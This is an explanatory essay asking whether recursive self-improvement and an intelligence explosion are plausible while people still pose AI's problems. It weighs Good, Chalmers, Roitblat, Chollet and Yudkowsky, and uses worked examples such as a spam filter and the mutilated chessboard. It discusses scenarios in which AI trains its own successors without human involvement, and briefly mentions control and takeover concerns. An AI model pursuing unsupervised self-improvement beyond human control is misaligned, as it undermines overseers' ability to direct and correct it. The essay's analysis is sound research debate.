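# Is an intelligence explosion plausible while people still formulate AI's problems?

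## What are recursive self-improvement, an intelligence explosion and problem formulation?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems are better at making the next improvements. An intelligence explosion is the extreme case, in which each gain makes the next one come faster, so that AI soon far exceeds human ability. Problem formulation is noticing that something is a problem, deciding that it is worth solving, and stating it so that somebody can search for a solution and recognise one.

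Few people dispute that humans have formulated AI's problems so far. They disagree about whether humans will continue to do so, and whether they must. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in May 2026 that people outside the technology have always had to come up with the ideas for improving it. Clark expects this to change, and put the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. The data scientist Herbert Roitblat (2025) argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that current and foreseeable models cannot get that far, because people do the hard part of each problem before the machine begins.

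### Good's explosion and Vinge's singularity

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic account of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

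Good's definition does a good deal of the work here. A machine that beats people at every intellectual activity also beats them at choosing problems, so Good never had to ask whether an explosion could start from a machine that lacked that one skill. (The philosopher David Chalmers later set the argument out premise by premise.)

Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), though he credits the mathematician John von Neumann with an earlier use. Vinge meant the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which progress would be so fast that "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

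A singularity in Vinge's sense does not need machines that work alone. Vinge listed four routes to it, and only one relies on computers that become superhumanly intelligent by themselves. The others are large computer networks together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. Vinge thought that combining people with machines was probably the easier route.

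Mathematicians use the same word more narrowly, for a quantity that grows to infinity by a finite date. Some models of AI progress predict such growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity, since something would interrupt the process first.

### Three claims that people run together

The vocabulary is inconsistent. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, found that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, some only for research without people, and some only for growth faster than exponential. The METR researchers had just finished a paper on the subject with seven other economists, and had stopped using the phrase as a technical term. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2026), charts the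 terms that authors have used since Good and shows that most appeared only once.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and gave them a definition that combined three claims: AI builds better AI, each round goes faster than the last, and past some point the process needs no people. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others, so it helps to name them separately.

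Speed-up is the claim that AI makes AI research go faster. It is the weakest of these claims and has been true in a small way for years. Ord cites a 2016 system that found better algorithms for training neural networks and a 2022 system that found a faster way to multiply matrices. Such feedback is common in technology. People still work as chip designers even though better chips run better chip-design software, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

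Full automation means that AI does all of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement in this sense, as a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. This report calls that "full recursive self-improvement". According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, many observers see a large gap between today's coding systems, whose work engineers organise and judge, and systems that would manage the whole effort. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for a middle ground, in which AI does much of the work under limited human direction, but says that anyone who claims this should state how much people still do and where. That seems a sensible rule, and much of the dispute is about which parts of the work people still do.

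Sustained acceleration is the claim that progress then keeps getting faster. An invented example shows how this differs from a speed-up. Suppose a certain amount of progress takes 12 months today. If AI halves that time once, each later round of equal progress takes 6 months. Research stays twice as fast, but there is no explosion. If instead each round halves the time of the next, the rounds take 12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on. The tenth takes about 17 hours, and all the rounds together, however many there are, take less than 24 months.

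Real research could not follow that second series for long. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the "generation time", and shows that however large each improvement is, growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. At present, a large training run alone can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. But growth can matter enormously without becoming infinite, and they define an explosion only as AI compressing years of advances into months or less. They judge that the productivity gains from AI are not yet large enough to start one, though newer systems are probably getting close.

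Full automation and sustained acceleration can also occur separately. AI could take over all the research, but the gains would fade if each new idea took more effort than the last. By contrast, in one of the futures that Anthropic sketches, the gains keep compounding while people still set the directions and judge the results.

The "self" in "recursive self-improvement" only means that the process feeds back into itself, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains. It does not imply a machine with a sense of self, or one program rewriting its own code. The improving system could be a whole company, including its people, AI models and testing software.

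### How people make a model

To see what people supply, it is easiest to follow one small model from start to finish. A spam filter will do.

Users of an email service complain about junk, and somebody decides that the company should write a program that sorts each message into "spam" or "genuine". The company could instead charge senders a fee, or let users accept mail only from people they know, but that person picks the version of the problem that a learning program can tackle.

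Then the data. The company collects, say, 100,000 old emails, and people label each one as spam or genuine.

The filter works on numbers, so an engineer has to choose a representation, a way of turning an email into numbers. A simple one is a list of 5,000 common words, with a 1 for each word the email contains and a 0 for each it lacks. The filter can't use anything the representation leaves out, which here includes the word order, the pictures and the sender's address.

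The model itself is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. In this filter every word has one, its weight. The program adds up the weights of the words in an email to get a total, z, and converts the total into a probability that the email is spam:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

At the start all the weights are zero, so every email gets p = 0.5, and the filter is useless.

An engineer now has to define what counts as a good guess by choosing an objective, the quantity that the system is built to raise or lower. A standard choice is to lower the average "loss", where the loss for each email is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the filter gave to the correct answer. If the filter gives a spam email a 0.9 probability of being spam, the loss is 0.11. If it gives a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3.

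The engineer also picks a learning method, here gradient descent, which moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For this formula the rule is short. Add to the weight of every word in the email

step size × (label − p)

where the label is 1 for spam and 0 for genuine. With a step size of 0.1, the first spam email adds 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05 to each of its words, and a genuine email pulls its words down. After many passes through the 100,000 emails, "prize" has a high weight and "agenda" a low one. This adjusting of parameters is training, and in this example it is all that the machine contributes.

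Finally, the engineer tests the filter on emails that were not in its training data and counts the mistakes. An evaluator is anything that scores a proposed solution, such as a test like this one, a program that checks mathematical proofs, a benchmark (a fixed set of problems for comparing models), a person, or another AI model. An evaluator's scores may not match the objective. The loss above gives the same penalty for a blocked job offer as for an advert that slips through, though no user would consider them equally bad.

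Large language models, the kind behind today's chatbots, go through the same stages on a vastly larger scale. The data are a large part of the text on the internet, the first objective is to predict the next piece of text, and the models have billions of parameters or more. All this takes compute, the computing power that developers use to train models, run them and carry out experiments. Compute is one reason the current debate is mostly about software. A better program can be used for AI research almost at once, as Chan and colleagues note, while factories usually need years before they can make better chips.

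The split between the engineer's part and the machine's part is also becoming less clear. Developers now run language models as agents, which take many steps by themselves. For example, an agent writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. An agent given the labelled emails and a target error rate could pick the representation, the loss and the learning method without help. That would be a well-specified task, meaning that someone set the goal and the test of success before the work began.

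### Two meanings of "value function"

Critics often object that an AI cannot write its own value function. They use the term to mean the objective, which people set by deciding what the system is for and expressing that as a quantity to raise or lower.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, the term has a different meaning. There the reward expresses the goal. The value function gives the total reward that the program can expect from a situation onwards:

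V(s) = the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here s is the situation, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards still to come, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If a chess program gets a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and γ is set to 1, the value of a position is the chance of winning from it. A person wrote the reward, but the program can estimate the values from its own games.

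Machines have produced their own value functions, in the textbook sense, for decades, so the critics' sentence is false if it uses the term that way. If the critics mean objectives, their claim is serious, and "objective" would be the clearer word.

### Five levels of research work

The claim that people still choose the problems is too broad to test, because there is no clear line between choosing problems and other kinds of work. Anthropic describes how its own staff's work changes as they gain experience. They first carry out tasks that someone else specified, then design the approach to a goal they are given, and eventually decide which problems are worth working on. This last stage needs to be broken down further, because writing a test, spotting a problem and allocating a budget are different jobs.

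| Level | What the worker decides | With the spam filter | In AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Carrying out a task | Only the details | Retrain the filter on last month's email | Run an experiment from a written plan |
| 2. Choosing a method | How to reach a given goal | Cut the errors on the test by a fifth, by any means | Make a training program faster while it still passes the same checks |
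| 3. Writing the score | What counts as success | Settle how many blocked adverts are worth one lost job offer | Build a benchmark for a skill that nobody has measured |
| 4. Posing the problem | What is wrong, and how to state it | Notice that fraudsters now imitate colleagues, and turn that into something a program can detect | Ask whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one |
| 5. Setting the agenda | Which problems get people, money and compute | Choose between work on spam and work on search | Decide what a laboratory does next year |

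Problem formulation covers levels 3 to 5. Research taste is the skill of judging which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing. It matters most at the top of the scale, but it is already needed at level 2, where somebody has to pick the next experiment.

The levels are not strictly ordered by difficulty. Keeping a very large training run going is level 1 work, but even good engineers can fail at it, while anyone can pose a problem, though not everyone can pose a useful one. The choice of representation is also hard to assign to a level. Replacing one word list with another changes the method, but a new way of looking at the data sometimes amounts to a new problem.

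Speed-up requires AI to handle only level 1, or levels 1 and 2, while full automation by definition requires all five. The real disagreement between the two sides is over how many levels AI must handle for sustained acceleration, which can't be settled by definition.

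## Why do critics say that AI cannot formulate its own problems?

The fullest version of the objection came out two years before ChatGPT. Roitblat (2020), in *Algorithms Are Not Enough*, argues that AI systems have only ever solved problems that people had already set up for them, and that nobody knows how to build one that sets up its own. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Every machine learning system consists of a representation, a way of measuring success and a method of updating.
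2. People supply all of these.
3. Their choices fix a space of possible settings, and learning means finding a path through that space.
4. Better learning methods find better paths. They do not produce new spaces.
5. A general intelligence has to produce new spaces, because many of the problems people face come without one.
6. So improving today's methods will not lead to general intelligence, or to machines that run away with their own development.

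The spam filter from the last section illustrates steps 2 and 3. It has 5,000 weights, so every possible version of it is a point in a space with 5,000 dimensions. Training moves the filter through that space towards a point with a low loss. The space contains the best filter of this kind, but it contains no filter that uses the sender's address, because the engineer left the address out. A faster computer would only reach the best point sooner.

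Roitblat does not expect the next technical advance to let AI formulate its own problems. TechTalks' *Why AI can’t solve unknown problems* quotes him on several proposals, including hybrids of neural networks with hand-written rules, and networks that learn without labelled data. He thinks these approaches make AI better at solving problems, but that they all still search a space of possible solutions without explaining where that space comes from.

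Roitblat's usual example is chess. Computers got good at it after people realised that they could treat the game as a tree, in which each position is a fork and each legal move a branch. A program that searches the tree can find a winning move. Roitblat says in the abstract of a talk, which Kim (2025) reposted as *Roadmap to Artificial General Intelligence*, that no search of a similar tree explains how people came up with their rules of thumb for searching the chess tree. He says that human invention depends on new representations, such as the tree.

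In step 6, Roitblat concludes that better machine intelligence "will not lead to runaway machine-led revolutions", as he puts it in *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, an article adapted from the book. This conclusion needs a premise that is not in steps 1 to 5, that an explosion requires a machine with general intelligence in his sense. Someone could accept everything he says about learning and still doubt this premise.

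### A chessboard with two corners missing

Roitblat distinguishes path problems from insight problems. In a path problem, the solver has a starting state, a goal and a set of moves, and has to find a route. In an insight problem, the solver has none of these and must first find a useful way to represent the situation. The solver of a path problem can usually tell whether it is getting closer to the goal, and most learning algorithms depend on that. With an insight problem, there may be no sign of progress until the solution is nearly complete.

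The standard example is the mutilated chessboard, a puzzle that the philosopher Max Black published in 1946. A chessboard's 64 squares can be covered by 32 dominoes, each the size of two squares. If two diagonally opposite corners are cut off, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares?

A solver can treat this as a path problem. A state is the board with some dominoes on it, a move adds one more, and the goal is a board with no empty squares. The solver puts dominoes down until no more fit, takes a few back and tries again. An intact board has 12,988,816 coverings, which gives an idea of the size of the search. A person would give up, but a computer could finish and report that no arrangement works. It would have to start again for a 10 by 10 board.

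We can number the rows and columns, and colour a square white if the sum of its row and column numbers is even and black if it is odd. Neighbouring squares differ by one in either the row or the column, so they have different colours, and every domino covers one white square and one black. The missing corners, at row 1, column 1 and row 8, column 8, have sums of 2 and 16, so both are white. That leaves 30 white squares and 32 black ones, but 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each, so they cannot cover the board.

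The searcher had to keep track of where every domino lay. With colours, it is enough to keep track of one number: black squares covered minus white squares covered. This starts at 0, every domino leaves it at 0, and a complete covering would need it to be 2. The same proof works for any board with an even number of rows and columns. (A real chessboard comes ready coloured, which gives away part of the answer.)

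Logicians have measured how much the change of view helps. Resolution is a simple rule of proof that lets you conclude "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C". According to *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021), the length of any proof of the chessboard result that uses only this rule must grow exponentially with the size of the board. Proofs also get long in practice. Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026), in *Apply All, Prove Once*, write that proofs generated by logic-solving programs often run to hundreds of millions of steps because they repeat the same pattern of reasoning. Proving the pattern once and reusing it can make them much shorter.

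A proof of the chessboard problem can avoid the exponential growth if it may introduce variables that did not appear in the original statement. This is about as close as formal logic comes to "representing the problem in a new way", and the 2021 paper describes a solver that does it automatically. Roitblat could fairly answer that people designed the procedure the solver follows, but a program can still take the step from the old representation to a new one.

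The puzzle is also an odd illustration of Roitblat's definition. The solver receives the board, the dominoes, a clear question and an obvious test of success, and lacks only a good way to represent the problem. Someone else has already noticed the problem and stated it. Finding a new representation for a problem is a different skill from posing one, and a machine could have either skill without the other. Roitblat's example is about representation, but the objection to an intelligence explosion is at least as much about posing problems.

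### What Roitblat says about language models

The 2025 paper calls the human contribution "anthropogenic debt". To be autonomous, a model would have to do for itself what people now do for it. Roitblat compares the model to a runner who drives almost to the end of a marathon and then walks across the line. He lists 17 things that people supply to a language model, including the training data, the number of layers, the training task, the prompt and the choice of problems. He lists only one thing that the machine supplies, the adjustment of parameters.

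On his account, a language model handles every problem by continuing a pattern in text. If the training text contains a pattern that fits, the model can paraphrase it, and otherwise it fails. So a model can produce the colouring argument, because people have explained it online many times, but it could not solve an insight problem that nobody had solved before.

Roitblat uses an analogy from a 1990 paper by the psychologists Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon, in which someone looks for a diamond in a large dark room. The searcher can grope along the floor, or stop and look for the light switch. Roitblat says that current models can do either, but cannot change from one to the other unless their designers built in both.

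The claim about unsolved problems is the easiest of these to check, and it has not held up. AI systems have since proved famous conjectures that had no written proof. But people had stated those conjectures, so the proofs don't show whether AI can pose problems of its own.

Roitblat's general defence against this sort of evidence is that success on a test never reveals how the system succeeded, and that inferring general intelligence from a correct answer is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. He is right about the logic, but investigators can still rule out other explanations. For example, if an answer did not exist when the model was trained, the model did not memorise it. The point hardly matters for an intelligence explosion, because an AI system that finds a better training method has sped up AI research whether or not it used general intelligence.

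The list of 17 also mixes very different items. Software can already handle some of them. AutoKeras, for instance, searches for a good network design, including the number of layers. Choosing which problems to solve is a much larger task, but it also takes up just one line in the list.

The list also does not separate work that people do once from work that they have to repeat. Roitblat discusses a 2024 experiment by Goh and colleagues that compared a language model's diagnoses with those of physicians. The researchers had put considerable time into refining the model's prompt, so he credits the prompt's writers with the difference in performance. That is a reasonable criticism of the comparison, but once somebody has written a good prompt, the model can use it for any number of patients. One-time work like this would barely slow a self-improving system, whereas work that people have to do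 afresh for each new problem would slow it.

### Do networks learn their own representations?

Many researchers would object to step 2, saying that modern neural networks learn their own representations. Roitblat disagrees in the book because people choose the network's structure, which determines the representations it can derive.

The spam filter can be used to check. Suppose that spam emails tend to contain either "invoice" or "password", while genuine emails from the accounts department contain both. The filter cannot learn this. It needs a positive weight on each word to catch the spam, and then an email with both words gets an even higher total. Now put an intermediate number, h, between the words and the total. Let h be 1 if both words are present and 0 otherwise, and give it a weight of −3. If each word has a weight of 1, then an email with one of the words scores 1 and counts as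 spam. An email with both scores

1 + 1 − 3 = −1

and counts as genuine. A network with a layer of such numbers can arrive at h through training, though no engineer thought of it or gave it a name.

So the network has learned a representation, in the sense of a useful combination of its inputs. Roitblat is still right that no amount of training will add the sender's address to those inputs. The disagreement is about how tight the limits are. They are very tight for a filter with 5,000 words, but loose for a large language model, because the model's inputs and outputs are text, which includes program code. The colouring argument is text, and so is a program that defines a new search problem with its own states, moves and goal. A model that writes such a program has followed a path through one space and produced a description of another. Nothing in step 4 rules that out, and experiments are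 needed to show how well models can do it.

People have fixed structures too. The brain limits what a person can represent, but people still invent things, so a fixed structure alone does not prevent invention.

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, tests the claim about rules of thumb. It learned by playing against itself, without human games or hand-made features. Within three days it was far better than any human player, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. The program found its own ways of judging a position, which Roitblat had treated as a human contribution, but people still chose the game and set winning as the goal.

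### How vague problems become clear ones

Roitblat takes his definition of a well-structured problem from Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who used it to reach nearly the opposite conclusion.

*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists six conditions for a problem to be well structured. The main ones are a definite test that a machine can apply to any proposed solution, a space that can represent the start, the goal and everything in between, and a set of legal moves. The computation required must also be practical. Very few problems meet these conditions. Even in chess, the best move is well defined only in principle, and a real program has to use an approximate score. Simon says the world contains only ill-structured problems, some of which people have formalized for a solver.

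Roitblat would agree so far. But Simon then asks how anyone solves an ill-structured problem, such as designing a house. At the start, the architect has no test of a good design and no list of the possible ones. The architect could use marble, plexiglass or ice. But the word "house" brings to mind a floor plan and a structure, "structure" a roof, supports and utilities, and "utilities" plumbing, electricity and heating. By the time the architect reaches the heating, the problem is well structured, because the task is to keep the rooms at 70 degrees when it is 5 below zero outside, given how much heat the walls let through. Simon calls the design well structured "in the small" and ill structured "in the large".

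A system that works like this needs a part that solves whatever clear problem is in front of it, and a large memory that recognises features of the current situation and keeps adding requirements, subgoals and options. The problem space therefore changes as the work goes on, and nobody has to lay it out beforehand. Simon found the same pattern in an old account of how the British navy designed battleships. The admirals set out roughly what they wanted, and around fourteen departments worked on the parts and settled conflicts in meetings.

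He concluded that AI would not need any new kind of mechanism to handle ill-structured problems. He conceded that people spend much of their effort structuring problems and only a fraction solving them afterwards. But he did not accept that structuring was all of the real work, because then only the first of a series of similar tasks would count as a problem.

This is a good answer to step 4, and later systems support part of it. Simon thought that the programs of his time lacked a very large memory of things that might be relevant. A language model trained on much of the internet comes close to having one, and an agent that breaks a vague request into subtasks, looks things up and revises its plan works much like the system in his diagram.

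This is only a partial answer, though. The architect's memory is full of categories such as "roof" and "heating" because people have been building houses for thousands of years. In Roitblat's best example, the category was missing. Researchers knew that networks with several layers could solve problems that single-layer ones could not, but they had no way to train them until some of them thought of backpropagation, which adjusts each parameter according to its share of the error. It is harder to see how breaking "train this network" into familiar parts would have produced backpropagation. In all of Simon's cases, somebody also already wanted the house or battleship to be built.

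### Problem finding

The psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied that earlier stage. They distinguished presented problems, which arrive already stated, from discovered ones, which the solver has to find. In the study behind *The Creative Vision* (1976), they asked 31 art students to arrange some of 27 objects on a table and draw the result, without telling them what the drawing should be about. Some students quickly picked a few objects and started drawing. Others handled many objects, examined them closely and kept changing the arrangement after they started drawing. Judges who didn't know how the students had worked tended to find the second group's drawings more original, and those students were also more likely to be successful artists some years later.

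This small study of artists found a correlation, so it can't show that the exploring caused the originality. But it does suggest that finding a problem is behaviour an observer can score. An experimenter could give an AI agent a loosely defined field and score it in much the same way.

Csikszentmihalyi later argued that creativity does not belong to a person alone. In his model, which Liu (1996) discusses alongside Simon's, a person produces variations on what a domain already contains, and the people who run that domain, called the "field", select which ones to keep. If so, a question becomes an important research problem partly because other researchers take it up. An AI system could propose excellent questions and still depend on people to take them up, at least until other AI systems made up much of the field.

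Some ways of looking for questions are also fairly mechanical. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) suggests searching for publications that contradict one another, measurements that existing theories predict badly, and unexplained clusters in data. A system could also estimate how much uncertainty an answer would remove. The same paper says that a system cannot decide by itself which human needs should come first. That puts the limit of what AI can do between posing a problem and setting the agenda, levels 4 and 5 in the earlier table, whereas Roitblat would put it much lower.

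Astronomers' experience so far fits Roitblat's view better. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026) applies Simon's distinction to astronomy and says that experienced researchers often find AI lacking at problem finding. It adds that scientists who leave all the problem solving to AI may lose the expertise they need to find problems.

### Chollet's bottlenecks

François Chollet, who created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, also rejects the intelligence explosion, but for different reasons. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (November 2017), he accepts that machines can improve machines. He says that this has been going on for a long time, that civilisation as a whole does the improving, and that the result is steady progress.

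One of his arguments is that general intelligence does not exist. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. In his view, intelligence is always fitted to a body, an environment and a culture, so a better brain alone would achieve little. His other main argument is about bottlenecks. In AI Podcast's interview clip *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he says that self-improvement is real, but that when one part of a system gets better, another starts to hold it back.

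Yudkowsky replies to the essay passage by passage. He says the theorem averages over worlds with no regularities, whereas ours has plenty. Some methods are more general than others. For example, a rule that learns how often a coin lands heads will do well with any biased coin and lose almost nothing with a fair one. To the claim that intelligence is tied to its environment, he answers that this is equally true of chimpanzees, yet humans still became much smarter than they are.

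Yudkowsky offers a thought experiment about bottlenecks. If AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster but their computers did not, he guesses that research would go perhaps 50 times faster. Chollet had written that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, but for that to be true, research would have to go hardly any faster. Yudkowsky also points out that the world economy has grown exponentially for a long time because people find ways around bottlenecks. He broadly agrees with Chollet that science has recently advanced at a steady pace, though he blames human institutions. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), who liked parts of Chollet's essay, disagrees in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*. He thinks science has been speeding up because its results include better tools for doing science.

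Yudkowsky's argument about general intelligence is more convincing than Chollet's. Chollet's point about bottlenecks still holds in a weaker form, which is that they limit the speed of progress by some amount nobody has established. That point also strengthens Roitblat's objection, because if a person has to formulate every problem before the machines can start, that person is the kind of bottleneck Chollet describes.

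### Does not, cannot yet, or never could

"AI cannot formulate its own problems" could mean that current systems cannot do so, that today's methods cannot produce a system that does, or that no possible algorithm can. Critics often switch between these claims, and evidence that would refute one may not refute another.

In *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter (2026) write that current AI models act on goals that people give them, and that whatever the models contribute to their own improvement happens inside a process that people started. The second point is true, but it doesn't show that people formulate the problems. Someone can start the process by telling an agent to look through a field and find something worth working on, which leaves the agent to formulate the problem.

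A well-documented case of an AI system finding a problem that mattered would refute this reading. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, supply a scale for judging such cases in mathematical research. At F-0, people give the system a specific problem. At F-1, they give it a broad aim or a first question, and it proposes a new conjecture or reformulation that changes the direction of the work. At F-2, they name only a general area, and the system picks out a question and explains why it is new and important before anyone chooses to pursue it. Close variants of known problems and questions justified only afterwards do not count as F-2. Tian and Narayanan think that AI is mostly changing how researchers find solutions, and that it is unclear whether it will much influence formulation. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) hints at some ability to formulate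 problems. In two case studies, it found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and interesting, though the agents had more trouble when those failed and they needed another approach.

Roitblat's own claim about today's methods would be weakened if a system built with them solved a problem that needed a new representation and whose answer was not in its training data. Researchers have devised tests along these lines. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025) uses Japanese children's riddles, which require seeing the question differently but very little knowledge. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines an "aha" moment in terms that a program can check: earlier versions of a model fail at a problem and rarely change their approach, while a later version does better when it changes approach partway through. Both tests use problems that people have set, so even a perfect score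 would refute only the part of the claim about insight.

"Today's methods" also needs a definition. If a language model with a memory and a search program starts to pose good problems, a critic can always say that the memory or the search program was the missing invention. Roitblat's claim is testable only if he says in advance which additions count as new.

Some critics also claim that no algorithm could ever formulate its own problems. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, J. Mark Bishop argues on philosophical grounds that computation will never reproduce all human mental abilities. He warns against the "first step fallacy", by which a monkey that climbs a tree could claim to be making progress towards the moon. A single program that clearly posed its own problems would refute the claim about problem formulation. No number of failures could confirm it, since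 the next program might succeed, so it has to rest on an argument about computation itself.

Roitblat sometimes sounds as if he agrees with Bishop, as when he writes that a step-by-step procedure cannot solve insight problems. But he told TechTalks that AI's flaws tend to come from its creators and are not inherent in computation. The 2025 paper says that general intelligence may be achievable, given inventions that nobody can yet predict, and that it may be only a small step away once those inventions arrive. This position is much less reassuring than the book's dismissal of a machine revolution, particularly if AI can help people find the missing inventions.

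## Does the explosion argument need machines that set their own problems?

Roitblat's conclusion about runaway machines depends on a premise he did not supply, that an explosion requires general intelligence in his sense. We can test this premise by checking what the explosion argument requires. Good's version does not help, because he defined his machine as one that outdoes people at everything. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, split the argument into steps that a critic can accept or reject one at a time.

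### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
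4. So there will be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of energy or a lack of interest.

To support premise 1, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues from evolution, as discussed below.

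Premise 2 relies on the idea of an extendible method, which is a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible because, as Chalmers points out, better sex does not produce more intelligent children. Copying brains is not obviously extendible either, since a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is probably extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

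Premise 3 is Good's argument as a mathematical induction. Call the first AI+ system AI₁, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between AI₁ and whoever made it. If every system AIₙ can create a system AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent by at least δ, enough steps will lead to AI++. To justify the claim that every system can do this, Chalmers needs to assume that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis.

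How far machine intelligence rises depends heavily on whether each generation's gain is as large as the last. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence passes 100 times its starting level at the 49th step. If the first gain is 10% but each later gain is half the previous one, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level, even though machines are improving machines at every step.

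Chalmers later discussed a parody of Good's argument in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his answer to 26 commentaries on the paper. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at every teaching activity. These activities include training teachers, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion" that nobody expects. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. This shows that Good's reasoning is not enough by itself, and that something about AI design in particular has to make the proportionality thesis true. Chalmers thought the success of his argument might largely depend on this thesis, and he was disappointed that none of the commentaries focused on it.

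Even if all three premises hold, they do not quite establish an explosion as defined here, in which each gain makes the next come faster. *Against the singularity hypothesis* treats accelerated growth as a separate part of the hypothesis, and Chalmers's argument needs separate support for it. He provides that support by adding that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

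### Where problem formulation comes in

Chalmers does not discuss problem formulation, but the argument relies on it in several places.

Premise 1 includes the ability to set problems by definition. An average human notices problems and states them, so a system as intelligent as an average human presumably does too. Roitblat would say that today's methods will never produce such a system, but that does not refute the premise, which allows centuries and any method. One such method is copying a human brain, and the copy would formulate problems if the original did.

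Premise 2 does not need machines that formulate anything. People built the first AI, and people can extend the method that produced it.

In premise 3, AIₙ takes over and has to create its own successor. To do that, it must find out what is wrong with the current design, choose which fault to work on and recognise a repair. A machine could be brilliant at solving problems that somebody has stated but useless at finding them. It would score highly on most tests of intelligence but be no better at designing its successor. Chalmers allows for this when he says that the proportionality thesis might fail because "systems that are more intelligent need not be better designers". Roitblat's objection is therefore a reason to doubt the proportionality thesis, and people who accept the thesis have to answer it.

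Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that does not mention intelligence. It needs a self-amplifying capacity, G, meaning that systems with more G can create systems with proportionately more G. His example is programming ability. If better programmers can write programs that are better programmers still, then programming ability will explode, and so will any ability that depends on it.

In this version of the argument, the machines need only enough skill at formulating problems to build a system with more G. A machine that improves programmers has to notice what its own programs do badly, but it doesn't have to notice that a theory in physics is incomplete or that a law is unfair. That is far less than general intelligence in Roitblat's sense, though it might still be more than a machine can do.

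Chalmers comes closest to the question when he considers AI that answers questions or carries out set tasks but has no goals of its own. He says any explosion with such systems would be "correspondingly limited", but he doesn't explain how. In his 2012 reply, he mentions a related suggestion by Francis Heylighen, who studies cybernetics, that a lack of values might slow an explosion. Neither distinguishes having a goal from working out which problems must be solved to reach it, but a system can do one without the other, as the Gödel machine below shows.

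### What a system gets back from improving itself

The proportionality thesis is about how much ability one generation passes on to the next. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats this as a question about returns on investment, namely how much extra thinking a system gets back when it uses its thinking to improve its own thinking.

He illustrates the question with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, though he warns that he is not arguing by analogy. The important number was k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron led to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut it down. In a bomb k may be about 2.3.

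A "fizzle" corresponds to k below 1. Suppose that the return on work is only the base-10 logarithm of the amount done. A system that does 1,000,000 units of work gets back 6. If it adds those 6 units to the original million, it gets back 6.000003, and further rounds achieve almost nothing. If k is slightly above 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate, as it has in the world economy, and if k is well above 1, there is an explosion.

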